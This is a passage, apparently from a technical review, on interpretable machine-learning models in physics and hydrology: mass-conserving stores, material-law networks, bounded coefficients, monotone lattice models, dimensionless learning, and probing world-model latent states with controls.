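This explained why the strict version predicted too little flow in early summer, especially in June. A model can underpredict flow because it is holding water back or because it has none left, and the two problems need different fixes. During the melt season, the strict version had already cut its trash flux almost to zero and opened its output gates much wider, but it still released too little water, so it had run out.

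The relaxed version also discarded snow. Its extra gate mostly removed water in winter, in addition to the trash flux, and added water in May and June, which improved the predicted flow. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gate, meant for unmeasured inflows, was making up for snow the model had failed to keep. Someone who saw only the scores might have taken the rise from 0.76 to 0.81 as evidence of hidden groundwater.

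The training procedure probably contributed to the fault. PECAN starts every prediction with empty stores and then reads a fixed number of days, which was 60 for the strict version. For a prediction on 15 June, that version starts reading in mid-April and never sees the snow that fell in January, so training could not have rewarded it for keeping that snow. Wang and colleagues name the resets as a possible cause, but point out that the relaxed version, which read 180 days, didn't develop a clearer snow store. They recommend carrying the stores over from one prediction to the next and adding an explicit snow component. The difference in window length also makes it hard to tell how much of the relaxed version's better score comes from the extra gate.

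The trash flux had the right unit, but a reader who took "losses" to mean evaporation would have been badly misled. The unit and the date made it possible to compare the flux with evaporation, and the comparison showed that the name was wrong. Wang and colleagues advise against treating such stores as specific physical quantities without further validation.

### Models with one to three stores

PECAN uses 32 or 48 channels per store in every square, and its designers give the individual channels no separate meaning. Wang and Gupta (2023), in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, started from the other end, with a single store for a whole basin. Each day the store gains the rain, releases one fraction of its water to the river and loses another fraction to the air. Training learns how the two fractions depend on conditions. For the river,

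fraction released = κ × σ(*a* + *b* × *z*),  *z* = (storage − mean) / standard deviation

where σ is the logistic function and κ is the largest fraction that the store can release. The gate reads *z*, a standardised copy of the storage, so that *a* and *b* stay close to the range from −1 to 1 and are easy to train. Nobody knows the mean and standard deviation of the storage before the model exists. Wang and Gupta therefore trained a first version without scaling, ran it over 40 years of weather, and took both constants from the simulated storage.

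The three designs pass the amount of stored water to their gates in different forms. The table shows the gate inputs for a store of 30 millimetres, before and after all the stores double. Where a design has several stores, a second one starts at 10 millimetres. The perceptron's inputs assume a mean of 20 millimetres and a standard deviation of 5.

| Design | Copy for the gates | At 30 mm | At 60 mm |
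|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-conserving LSTM | share of the total | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PECAN | 0.9 × share + 0.1 × amount | 3.68 | 6.68 |
| Mass-conserving perceptron | standardised amount | 2 | 8 |

Only the first copy gives the gates no information about the total. PECAN's mixture keeps the total, but its value depends on the unit, since the same 30 millimetres would give 0.98 in centimetres. PECAN also normalises the result before computing its gates, which weakens both effects. The standardised copy keeps the total and gives the same value in any unit if the builder also converts the two constants.

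The perceptron's gate can therefore respond to how wet the basin is, and people can read what it has learned. For the Leaf River in Mississippi, the store released almost nothing below about 590 millimetres and a steady 4.8 per cent a day above about 800. The parameters *a* and *b* mean little to a hydrologist, but the curve is easy to interpret once its horizontal axis is in millimetres. Its midpoint, where *a* + *b* × *z* = 0, is at a storage of mean − (*a*/*b*) × standard deviation.

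Wang and Gupta used such a model to test two explanations for missing water separately. In one version, training could correct the recorded rain. The learned correction added water on days with more than about 130 millimetres of rain, as one would expect if gauges miss some of the heaviest rain, but the predictions hardly improved. In another version, the store could exchange water with its surroundings, which improved predictions a great deal in dry years. For 1952, the year with the smallest flood peak, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean flow. The result fits the idea that groundwater enters the basin in dry periods, though PECAN shows that such a term can also compensate for something else.

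Physical restrictions beyond conservation can also lower a model's scores. When Wang and Gupta stopped the model from losing more water to the air than the weather could evaporate, the median yearly score fell from 0.85 to 0.84, and the worst year's score from 0.44 to 0.30.

Larger models can combine several of these units. Wang and Gupta (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron*, built one with 20 parameters. It has stores for soil moisture, the river channel and groundwater, and a bypass for rain that runs straight off the surface. On the same river with the same inputs, an LSTM with six cells and 223 parameters was only marginally better, and one with three cells had a lower median score. They measured performance with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation with errors in the mean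 and the variability, so these results can't be compared with the Nash–Sutcliffe figures above. A single river also provides little training data for a large network, and the comparison doesn't show how the perceptron would do against an LSTM trained on hundreds of basins.

The same study shows that the level of such a store may not be the actual amount of water in the ground. Adding a second outlet to the one-store model raised the median score only from 0.84 to 0.85, but it cut the average storage from 549 to 269 millimetres, and at most one of those storage figures can be right. A store of 40 millimetres that releases 10 per cent produces the same flow as a store of 80 that releases 5 per cent. If the gates are flexible enough, one can add a constant to the storage on every day, lower the fractions to match, and leave every predicted flow unchanged. Rain and flow records can therefore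 determine how much the storage rises or falls, but they may not determine its zero point. A builder can safely report that the basin has gained 30 millimetres since last week, but reporting how much it holds requires at least one measurement of the water in the ground.

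## Building designers' knowledge into a model

A mass-conserving network has one law built in, but designers often know more about their system. They may know an equation for part of it, the range in which a coefficient must lie, the direction of an effect, or just the units of every measurement. Building this knowledge into a model gives some of its variables a meaning that readers can check. But training still adjusts everything the designer leaves free, so a variable can have the right unit and obey the right equation while its values are wrong.

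### Material laws inside a network

How a part made of fibre-reinforced plastic bends depends on its fibres and on the material around them, the *matrix*. Engineers can't simulate every fibre in a large part, so they attach a small detailed simulation, the *micromodel*, to each point of a coarser one. The coarse simulation passes each micromodel a strain, a unitless relative deformation, and gets back the average stress in megapascals. Solving all the micromodels at every step is very slow, so engineers often train a network to replace them.

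Maia, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency*, studied one such network, the Physically Recurrent Neural Network. It has three parts:

- The *encoder* multiplies the overall strain by learned weights to give a local strain for each of 2 to 30 fictitious material points.
- The *material layer* applies the micromodel's own law for the matrix to each point. The law gives the stress and, once the material yields, the permanent strain, which the layer keeps for the next step.
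- The *decoder* multiplies the points' stresses by learned positive weights and adds them up to give the overall stress.

The network's only memory is the quantities in the material law. A reader who knows the law therefore knows what each remembered number stands for and how it can change, which is not true of an LSTM cell. However, the points don't correspond to places in the material, so it is an open question whether their stresses resemble the real ones.

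Maia and colleagues compared several decoders. In the micromodel, the overall stress is the volume-weighted average of the local stresses. The original *dense* decoder lets any stress at any point contribute to any overall stress. In one trained network, the largest weight for the overall horizontal stress belonged to a point's vertical stress. The *component* decoder allows only horizontal stresses to contribute to the overall horizontal stress, and likewise for the other components. The *point* decoder also gives all the stresses at a point the same weight, as volume averaging does. The *thermodynamically consistent* decoder reuses the encoder's weights, which guarantees that the energy going into the material as a whole equals the weighted sum of the energy going into the points. Each decoder has a *normalised* version, whose weights must add up to 1.

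The networks were trained on one to five simulated loading paths and tested on 150 others. The table shows the results for the normalised decoders. Its last two columns compare the points' stresses with the matrix's true stresses, which were not used in training.

| Normalised decoder | Error in overall stress, larger training sets | Error in mean matrix stress | Error in maximum matrix stress |
|---|---|---|---|
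| Dense | below 5% | high | high |
| Component | below 5% | lower | below 20% at best |
| Point | about 12% | lower | high |
| Thermodynamically consistent | below 5% | high | high |

The lowest error for the mean matrix stress was about 10 per cent. Without normalisation, no decoder matched the true stresses well. The thermodynamically consistent network was the most accurate overall, with an error below 10 per cent after training on a single path. However, its internal stresses agreed poorly with the true ones.

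This can happen in a network with one point and one stress component. Suppose the matrix has a stiffness of 3,000 megapascals, and an overall strain of 0.001 should give a stress of 12 megapascals. With an encoder weight of 2, the local strain is 0.002 and the local stress is 6 megapascals. The decoder multiplies by the same weight and returns the correct 12. Energy also balances, since a further overall strain of 0.0001 takes 12 × 0.0001 = 0.0012 megajoules per cubic metre, and the point receives the same amount, 6 × 0.0002. But the internal stress is wrong if the overall stress is meant to be an average of the local stresses, because a single point that makes up the whole material should then carry all 12 megapascals.

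A normalised component decoder would have to give the single point a weight of 1, which forces the encoder weight to 4 and the local stress to 12. Normalising the thermodynamically consistent decoder leaves the encoder's weights free, because the rule applies to a separate factor for each point. The normalised dense decoder's weights add up to 1, but it can still build a horizontal stress out of vertical ones. Normalisation was therefore necessary for agreement in these tests but not sufficient. The point decoder is normalised and keeps the stress components separate, but it was too rigid to fit even its training paths to better than about 10 per cent.

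Even in the best networks, the permanent strains matched their true values much less closely than the stresses did. Maia and colleagues warn that the agreement may not hold for materials with a more complicated structure, and advise checking it for each material before relying on it.

The internal variables could be used to predict failure, which researchers have linked to the largest hydrostatic stress (the average of the normal stresses in all directions) in the matrix. When Maia and colleagues read this maximum directly from component networks trained on four or five paths, the average error was about 24 per cent. They then added the true maximum to the training targets, much as concept bottleneck models train internal variables on labels that people supply. With ten points and five paths, the errors in the maximum and in the overall stress were both between 7 and 10 per cent. Where true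 values of an internal variable are available, even for a few cases, training on them is a more direct way to make the variable match its name than restricting the weights.

### Coefficients within physical bounds

The material constants in that network were known in advance. Often the designer trusts an equation but doesn't know its coefficients, which may also vary from case to case. A network can then estimate them, and a simple formula keeps each one within a plausible range. If the network's unrestricted output is *u* and σ is the logistic function,

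coefficient = low + (high − low) × σ(*u*)

The designer might choose a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for the coefficient of friction between a tyre and the road. An output *u* of 0 then gives a coefficient of 0.5, and an output of 2 gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.80. The coefficient has the same unit as the two bounds, and *u* doesn't need one.

*Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026) describes Deep Dynamics, a model of an autonomous racing car. A network estimates the tyre and drivetrain coefficients from the car's recent motion and control inputs. A layer called the Physics Guard uses a formula to keep the coefficients within bounds, and the equations of motion then predict the car's next state. The training data was 13,418 samples taken at 25 per second, about nine minutes of driving. *DynSSM* (2026), another vehicle model, clips its coefficients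 to their bounds instead.

Both methods can leave a coefficient stuck. In the friction example, the slope of the coefficient with respect to *u* is 0.2 at *u* = 0 but only 0.002 at *u* = 6, where the coefficient is 0.898, so gradient descent moves it a hundred times more slowly there. With ordinary clipping, the slope outside the range is zero. *Fine-Tuning Hybrid Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Vehicle Dynamics Model Estimation* (2024) warns that a stuck tyre coefficient can also distort the others, because the tyre equations combine them.

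If a coefficient sits at its bound in case after case, its range may be too narrow, training may have stalled, or the coefficient may be making up for an error elsewhere. Suppose a model calculates a braking car's stopping distance as *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is speed, *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is gravity. At 20 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car stops in 29 metres. If the speed is entered in kilometres per hour, as 72, the coefficient would have to be 9.1 to give the same distance. Training then drives the coefficient towards its upper bound of 0.9 on dry, wet and icy roads alike, which gives anyone who looks at the values a reason to check the inputs.

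Smaller errors don't show up like this, because the bounds guarantee only that a value is plausible, not that it is correct. If the road slopes down by 5 per cent and the model assumes it is flat, the estimated friction will be about 0.65 instead of 0.70.

### Learning the parameters of a river model

Hydrologists have long needed such coefficients. Their conventional models contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as one that sets how much rain runs off the surface instead of soaking in. Hydrologists usually tune these parameters separately for each location, which takes thousands of model runs and often gives neighbouring places very different values.

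Tsai, Feng and colleagues (2020) proposed *differentiable parameter learning* in *From calibration to parameter learning*, the preprint of a *Nature Communications* article (Tsai and colleagues, 2021). One network takes facts about each location, such as soil and terrain, and outputs the hydrological model's parameters. The model uses these to make a prediction, and the prediction error trains the network for all locations at once. This requires the slope of the error with respect to every parameter. VIC, the hydrological model in their main experiment, doesn't supply slopes, so they first trained an LSTM to imitate it. The LSTM's soil moisture had a median correlation of 0.91 with VIC's, which leaves some room for the parameters to compensate for the LSTM's errors.

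After training on satellite measurements of soil moisture across the United States, the method matched them about as well as conventional tuning did. With the densest training data, it reached an acceptable error in 11 minutes, compared with 1,004 minutes for conventional tuning. Its map of the runoff parameter varied smoothly and followed the climate and terrain, while the conventionally tuned map looked almost random.

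The smooth map is weak evidence that the parameters are right, because a single network given similar data about neighbouring places will tend to output similar parameters for them anyway. Evaporation, which the training had not used, provides a better test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the spatial pattern of evaporation scored 0.55 against an independent satellite estimate with the learned parameters, 0.38 after conventional tuning and 0.44 with VIC's standard parameters. The satellite estimate also has errors, and Tsai and colleagues say that no method can be expected to find the most realistic parameters from soil moisture alone.

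Later models gave the network more freedom. In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022), the network can set some parameters of HBV, a simple model built from water stores, to a new value every day. There are no true values to train these parameters against, so a parameter that changes daily can absorb errors in the weather data or the equations. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) examined the accuracy and interpretability of models with such changing parameters. The models could still recover variables that had not been training targets, but they did not outperform purely data-driven models, and the paper concludes that access to these extra variables is their one remaining advantage.

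Other comparisons are more favorable to models with built-in knowledge. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that the hybrid model was about as accurate as an LSTM in most cases and had slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports that a conventional structure with 35 fixed parameters per river basin matched the median score of two LSTMs with the same inputs on three continents. If that result holds up, the structure of the equations may matter more than letting a network vary their parameters.

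### Parameters that the data leave open

Even with physical equations and sensible bounds, the data may not determine a model's parameters. Hydrologists call it *equifinality* when different versions of a model fit the observations equally well. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) gives the example of evaporation, which is the sum of water that plants release, water from the soil and rain that evaporates from leaves. A network trained only to match the total may split 3 millimetres into 2.0, 0.8 and 0.2 or into 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and both splits have the right units and the right total.

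The review *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences* (2023) lists progress on equifinality, where different parameter values fit the data equally well, among the benefits of differentiable parameter learning. Training on many places at once rules out parameter values that suit only one of them, but it can't separate two parameters that have the same effect everywhere.

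Fitting a model to simulated observations tests whether the fit recovers the true parameters, because their values are known. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) ran this test on a climate model and matched the simulated output closely. But in each case only two or three of the parameters came out right, and most were far from their true values. A builder can run the same test on any model of this kind and report only the parameters it recovers.

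The choice of structure can be just as uncertain. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) compared two ways of assembling mass-conserving units, one based on traditional hydrological designs and the other more like a neural network. The two approaches led to the same architecture in only 173 of 513 basins, with no correspondingly large difference in accuracy. The number of stores, one or two, was the same in 386 basins. It is therefore safer to report the number of stores than what each store represents.

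### Effects that may go in only one direction

For house prices there is no equation to build in, but a designer may be sure that an extra room never lowers the price and that a longer walk to the station never raises it. A *lattice model* can enforce such rules. It passes each input through a separate *calibration curve*, a line with a few bends that converts the original unit into a number from 0 to 1. Unlike the calibration of a finished score, this curve acts on an input, and training fits it along with the rest of the model. The model then uses the converted inputs to look up the result in a small table, the *lattice*, interpolating between entries.

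Suppose the curve for distance falls from 1 at the station to 0.8 at 500 metres, 0.2 at 2,500 metres and 0 at 6,000 metres, and the curve for rooms gives four rooms a value of 0.6. The lattice holds four prices:

| | Far from the station (0) | At the station (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest rooms (0) | 100,000 euros | 160,000 euros |
| Most rooms (1) | 300,000 euros | 560,000 euros |

A house at 1,500 metres lies halfway between two bends, so its distance value is 0.5. With four rooms, the price is

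0.4 × 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 300,000 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 160,000 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 560,000 = 310,000 euros

The price rises with rooms everywhere if the curve for rooms never falls and each price in the lower row is at least as high as the one above it. Training enforces both conditions at every step, so the rule holds for all houses, not just those in the data. Designers can add other rules in the same way, for example that each further kilometre matters less than the one before.

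Every learned number in this model has a meaning. The table entries are prices of extreme houses, and the curves show where distance matters. For a four-room house, the price falls by 180,000 euros over the whole range of distances, by 72 euros per metre over the first 500 metres but only about 10 over the last 3,500. However, each further input doubles the number of table entries, so 20 inputs would require over a million. Designers then usually combine many small lattices, which are harder to read together.

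A rule that seems obvious can be wrong. Houses right beside the railway may be cheaper because of the noise. Suppose that houses within 100 metres sell for 290,000 euros on average and an equal number between 100 and 200 metres for 310,000. A model whose predicted price cannot rise with distance can do no better than 300,000 for both. It overvalues the first group and undervalues the second by 10,000 euros each, and the curve shows only a flat stretch. An unexpected flat stretch is therefore a reason to check the rule, just as a coefficient at its bound is. Comparing the model with an unrestricted version on those houses will show whether the rule is the cause.

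The rules also apply with all other inputs held fixed, which may not be what the designer intended. If floor area is another input, the rule for rooms applies to houses of the same size, and buyers may well pay less for a house divided into more, smaller rooms.

A rule that more past referrals can never lower a child's predicted risk would not stop an explanation from showing those referrals as lowering it, because the explanation measures their effect against a comparison group.

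### Scaling by physics instead of by the sample

Even a designer who knows no equation and no direction of effect usually knows the units, and these alone can rule out most possible formulas. Take the period *T* of a pendulum, in seconds. It might depend on the length *L* in metres, the strength of gravity *g* in metres per second squared, and the mass *m* in kilograms. To find a pure number, one looks for exponents that make the units of *T* × *L*ᵃ × *g*ᵇ × *m*ᶜ cancel:

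- seconds: 1 − 2*b* = 0, so *b* = ½
- metres: *a* + *b* = 0, so *a* = −½
- kilograms: *c* = 0

A pendulum's period *T*, its length *L* and gravity *g* can be combined into a *dimensionless group*, *T* × √(*g*/*L*). For small swings, this equals 2π, or about 6.28, for every pendulum. A one-metre pendulum has a period of 2.01 seconds on Earth and 4.94 seconds on the Moon, where *g* is 1.62 m/s², but the group has the same value in both places. Measuring length and gravity in feet instead of metres doesn't change it either. Wide swings take longer, so the value is higher, at about 7.42 for a pendulum released from the horizontal. A model therefore has to learn only how the group depends on the angle, instead of how the period depends on angle, length, gravity and mass.

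Standardisation also removes the seconds, but the resulting value depends on which other pendulums are in the training set. If the set contains pendulums on Earth with a mean period of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the one-metre pendulum has a standardised period of 0.02 on Earth and 9.8 on the Moon. The dimensionless group divides the period by √(*L*/*g*), a time set by the pendulum's length and local gravity (0.32 seconds on Earth), so 6.28 means "6.28 times this pendulum's natural time" in any sample. Multiplying by 0.32 seconds converts it back to the period on Earth.

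Villar, Yao and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022). A model is *units-equivariant* if changing the units of its inputs changes its output the way the units require. Their program lists the exponents of each input's units, finds the combinations of inputs whose units cancel, trains any ordinary model on those combinations, and multiplies the model's output by a combination of inputs that has the required unit. The number of independent dimensionless combinations is the number of inputs minus the number of independent units.

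The method was tested on two pendulums joined together, each with a spring for a rod. The table gives the relative error of the predicted motion for two networks of equal size.

| Test data | Inputs with units | Dimensionless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| Every quantity that involves kilograms multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, spring constants and lengths from a wider range | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

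On familiar data the dimensionless network was no better. The result in the second row holds by construction, because the kilograms cancel and the network receives the same inputs as before. The error still rises a little because the error measure mixes quantities with different units. The third row is better evidence about new situations, where the dimensionless network's error was less than a quarter as large.

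In another test, Villar and colleagues searched for the formula for the energy of a single pendulum on a spring. Their rules allowed 187,500 candidate terms, of which 286 were dimensionless. With those 286, the regression found the exact formula. When they added 500 randomly chosen terms with units, the regression no longer found it.

Units alone don't determine which group to use. The square of the pendulum's group, *T*²*g*/*L*, is also dimensionless, with a value of about 39.5. Beneddine (2022), in *Nonlinear input feature reduction for data-based physical modeling*, found that different powers of a suitable group often work about equally well as a network's input. The designer can therefore usually choose the form that readers already know.

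The method needs a complete list of inputs, including constants that are the same in every row of the data. A designer who leaves out *g* because all the pendulums are on Earth will notice at once, since no combination of metres and kilograms gives seconds. Other omissions produce a working model that is wrong. Villar and colleagues give the example of the light that a hot body emits at each wavelength. If the inputs are wavelength *λ*, temperature *T*, the speed of light *c* and Boltzmann's constant *k*, which links temperature to energy, there are four inputs and four independent units. That leaves no dimensionless group, so the only possible model is

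intensity = constant × *ckT*/*λ*⁴

With a constant of 2, this formula fits long wavelengths well. At 5,800 kelvin, roughly the Sun's surface temperature, it is only about 0.1 per cent too high at a wavelength of one millimetre. For green light, at 500 nanometres, it gives about 29 times the correct value. The missing input is Planck's constant *h*, which Max Planck introduced around 1900 to explain measurements of thermal radiation. Including *h* gives one dimensionless group, *hc*/(*λkT*), and the correct law depends on it.

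The method cannot discover a missing constant, but its errors can show that one is missing. If the list of inputs were complete, the ratio of measured to predicted intensity would stay close to 1 at every wavelength. Here the ratio falls steadily as the wavelength gets shorter, and plotting it against each raw input would show the designer which inputs the error varies with.

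## Finding physical quantities in variables learned without units

Someone who designs a model from scratch can choose its units and build in its equations. Most people who want to inspect a model have to take it as it is, with thousands of unlabelled activations. They can still look for a known quantity in those activations if they can measure it independently in some cases.

### Fitting a probe

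A *probe* is a small model that someone trains to read a known quantity out of another model's internal variables. Suppose an engineer has a network that takes camera images of a robot, and wants to know whether its activations contain the position of an object on the table. The engineer collects images for which the true position is available, runs the network on them without changing its weights, and saves the list of activations **h** for each image. The usual probe is linear:

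position = **w** · **h** + *b*

Regression on the labelled images finds **w** and *b*. The labels are in millimetres, so the probe's output is too, and each entry of **w** is in millimetres per unit of one activation. If someone uses the network's rescaling freedom to multiply an activation by 10, refitting the probe divides the matching weight by 10 and the probe's output stays the same. Most studies use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. This penalty depends on the size of the activations, so the engineer should standardise them first.

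The engineer then tests the probe on new images. Neighbouring frames of a recording look almost the same, so a random split of the frames would put near-copies of the training frames into the test set. Holding out whole recordings avoids this.

Many studies report only *R*², which measures how much better the estimates are than always guessing the average position. A typical error of 30 millimetres gives an *R*² of 0.91 if the object's positions have a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, but only 0.12 if the standard deviation is 32 millimetres. A gripper that has to come within 10 millimetres of the object will usually miss in both cases, so readers need the error in millimetres to judge whether the estimates are good enough to use.

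A correlation, like the one for the snow cells of the mass-conserving LSTM, is even less informative because it doesn't show whether the amounts are right. Much of the evidence on ordinary LSTMs in hydrology consists of correlations. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, fitted linear probes to networks that predict river flow in Great Britain. The networks' training data contained no measurements of soil water or snow, yet the probes' outputs correlated with independent estimates of both. This suggests that the networks represent stored water.

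### What a few labels can restore

How many labels a probe needs depends on *identifiability*, meaning whether the data and the model's structure determine a hidden variable uniquely or only up to some transformation. Identifiability depends largely on which transformations the later layers can reverse.

If a learned linear layer comes next, it can compensate for any change of scale or zero point. Suppose a memory cell follows the snowpack in this way, and reads 0.2 when the ground is bare and 0.7 when the snow holds 150 millimetres of water. These two labelled cases, or *anchors*, restore both the unit and the zero:

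snow water = 300 mm × (cell − 0.2)

A reading of 0.5 then means 90 millimetres. Training may also have mixed several quantities together, so that each variable contains some snow and some soil water. If *n* quantities are mixed linearly across *n* variables, recovering each quantity requires *n* weights and a constant, and therefore at least *n* + 1 anchors, or more if the measurements are noisy.

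If a model's later layers are nonlinear, the power of a learned variable may also be undetermined, as Beneddine's results with dimensionless groups suggest. Suppose a hidden variable is a constant times an unknown power of a length, and it equals 3 at 2 metres and 12 at 4 metres. Doubling the length multiplies the variable by four, so the power is 2, the constant is 0.75, and a value of 27 means 6 metres. A straight line through the same two known points would give 7.3 metres, an error that a third known point would reveal.

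Very flexible later layers can undo almost any invertible function. A single continuous variable then keeps only the order of its values, possibly reversed, so the engineer needs anchors along the whole range to interpolate between. With several variables, even the order of each one's values may be lost, because an invertible function can mix the variables differently at different values.

### Counting the variables in a video

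In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find the variables of a physical system from video alone. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but two variables are enough to describe a swinging pendulum, usually its angle and angular velocity. Other pairs could also work. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy, though strictly these leave out which side the pendulum is on and which way it is moving.

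They first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, with all the information passing through a list of activations. To count the variables, they looked at how closely the activation lists for different moments are packed. If the system has *d* variables, the number of neighbours within a small distance *r* grows in proportion to *r*ᵈ. Doubling the distance gives about 4 times as many neighbours for two variables and 16 times for four. Stretching or smoothly bending the space does not change this exponent, so data can determine the number of variables without determining their values.

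The counts were right for the systems where the answer is known (two for a single pendulum, four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one), but nobody knows the correct number for a flame. Chen and colleagues also rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the method used some knowledge of mechanics.

A second network then compressed the activations into that many numbers, which Chen and colleagues call *neural state variables*. These have no units, so Chen and colleagues had to train another network, with five layers, to convert them into degrees and joules, using physical labels for 30 per cent of the data. The table gives this network's errors for the single pendulum, and the errors of the same kind of network when given two principal components of the original activations.

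| Input to the five-layer network | Angle | Angular velocity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neural state variables | 6.2° | 43° per second | 0.35 J |
| Two principal components of 8,192 activations | 20.0° | 135° per second | 0.94 J |
| Two principal components of 64 activations | 63.2° | 252° per second | 1.22 J |

Such a large probe can do a lot of calculation itself, so a low error in the first row would be weak evidence on its own. The other rows had the same labels and the same number of inputs, and their much larger errors show that the neural state variables contain more information about the pendulum's state. An error of 6 degrees would still be useless for a pendulum that swings only 5 degrees to each side.

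Some uses of learned variables, such as prediction, don't require units. When Chen and colleagues predicted images of the double pendulums many steps ahead, the images soon blurred or turned into plain background if each step passed through 64 or 8,192 activations. They stayed recognisable for much longer if each step passed through the neural state variables.

### Comparing the probe with a control

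A successful probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's activations, but not how it came to be encoded there. This matters especially for *world models*, networks that predict an environment's next state, usually as a list of activations called the latent state. People often hope that such a network must learn physics to predict well.

*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) fitted ridge probes to the latent states of world models for simulated robot arms. For comparison, it fitted the same kind of probe to the activations of ResNet-18, an image network trained to classify everyday photographs, without any robot data.

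| Quantity | Error with the robot model | Error with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Object position, one-arm task | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Gripper position, one-arm task | 34 mm | 29 mm |
| Gripper orientation, one-arm task | 10.5° | 10.4° |
| Object position, two-arm task | 84 mm | 88 mm |

An and colleagues conclude that the latent state retains physical information, and the errors support that conclusion. The errors do not show that training on the robot's task created this information, because general-purpose image features contain about as much of it. The world model also learned the effects of the robot's actions, which the image network could not supply. In the one-arm task, giving the world model the wrong actions made its prediction error about 21 times as large.

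The probe's own error also limits what it can measure. When An and colleagues used probes to read object positions from the world model's predictions, the error was 21.9 millimetres, compared with 25.3 millimetres for latent states computed from real observations. With errors that large, a prediction that was 5 millimetres off would be hard to distinguish from a perfect one.

An untrained copy of the network is another useful control. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one with recordings from a real robot, including camera images, hand position and wrist force. The table gives the *R*² of linear probes that predict force on tasks not covered in training. A negative value means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

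| World model | Force now | Force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Trained to predict images, position and force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Trained to predict images only | −0.16 | −0.10 |

All three networks receive the current force as an input, and a probe can find it even when the weights are random. The 0.88 alone therefore does not show that training taught the network about force. Training did help with the later force, which the network has to work out from the past. In the last row, training made the force unreadable to the probe, even though the network still received the sensor readings.

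For a builder choosing a control, the main options are these:

| Control | What an equally good result would mean |
|---|---|
| Always guess the average | The probe has found nothing |
| The same network before training | The architecture passes the quantity through from the inputs |
| A network trained for another purpose | General features are enough |
| A model trained directly on the raw observations | The probe recovers about as much as a purpose-built estimator |

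### When a probe finds too little

Tan and colleagues needed the last of these controls for PokeWorld, a simulated environment in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass, drag and stiffness change between episodes, but its appearance stays the same. Drag slows a gliding object exponentially. After 0.8 seconds, the object has 67 per cent of its speed left at the lowest simulated drag and 4 per cent at the highest.

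While the finger is pushing, its force hides most of this effect. An estimator that Tan and colleagues trained directly on the observations recovered drag with an *R*² of 0.41 during contact, and one that received the object's true position and velocity reached only 0.63. Linear probes on the latent states of six world models reached 0.07 to 0.14, so the observations contained considerably more information about drag than the probes recovered. On free glides, the direct estimator was almost perfect. The probe on the world model that received and predicted all the sensor data did much better than during contact, but still clearly worse than the estimator.

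A quantity that a linear probe reads poorly may still be present in the model in a nonlinear form. This seems to have been true of drag, because the world model predicted shorter glides for objects with more drag, and the effect was 1.04 times as strong as in the simulator. After Tan and colleagues added training targets that made drag almost perfectly readable on glides, the resulting model predicted *longer* glides for objects with more drag. Since a probe can't show whether a model uses a quantity correctly, a builder who wants to know has to change that quantity and see how the output responds.

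How well the probes could read a quantity depended strongly on what the network had to predict. Stiffness hardly changes an object's path, but it does change the peak force on the finger. A world model that received touch data but predicted only future latent states gave an *R*² of about zero for stiffness. One that had to predict touch without receiving it reached 0.43, and one that both received and predicted touch reached 0.50. Predicting further ahead also helped. Velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the sixteenth, and adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the *R*² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64 in one comparison.

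### Adding physical labels during training

If a probe finds too little and retraining is possible, the builder can use physical labels in training. Robots already record their own joint angles, so collecting these labels takes almost no extra work. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds two small networks to an existing world model, LeWM. One predicts the robot's state from a single latent state, and the other predicts how far the joints have turned between two latent states. Their errors count towards the training error, which pushes the latent states to contain this information. Yan and colleagues discard both networks after training, so the finished model, PSG-JEPA, runs as fast as LeWM.

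Adding physical labels made the biggest difference for the gripper's rotation. The correlation between the probe's reading and the true angle was at most 0.11 without the labels and up to 0.98 with them. Even a correlation of 0.98 leaves an error of about a fifth of the standard deviation, or 10 degrees if the angles have a standard deviation of 50. The improvement is not surprising, since the gripper's orientation was one of the quantities the model was trained on. Gripper velocity was not itself a training target, but the linear probe's correlation for it still rose from 0.44 to 0.69.

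Yan and colleagues also trained a small planner on each set of latent states and removed one kind of label at a time. Success in the table is the share of goals the robot reached after the planner was trained for five passes through its data.

| Physical labels in training | Mean correlation, robot state | Mean correlation, changes | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeWM) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7% |
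| Robot state only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3% |
| Joint-angle changes only | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3% |
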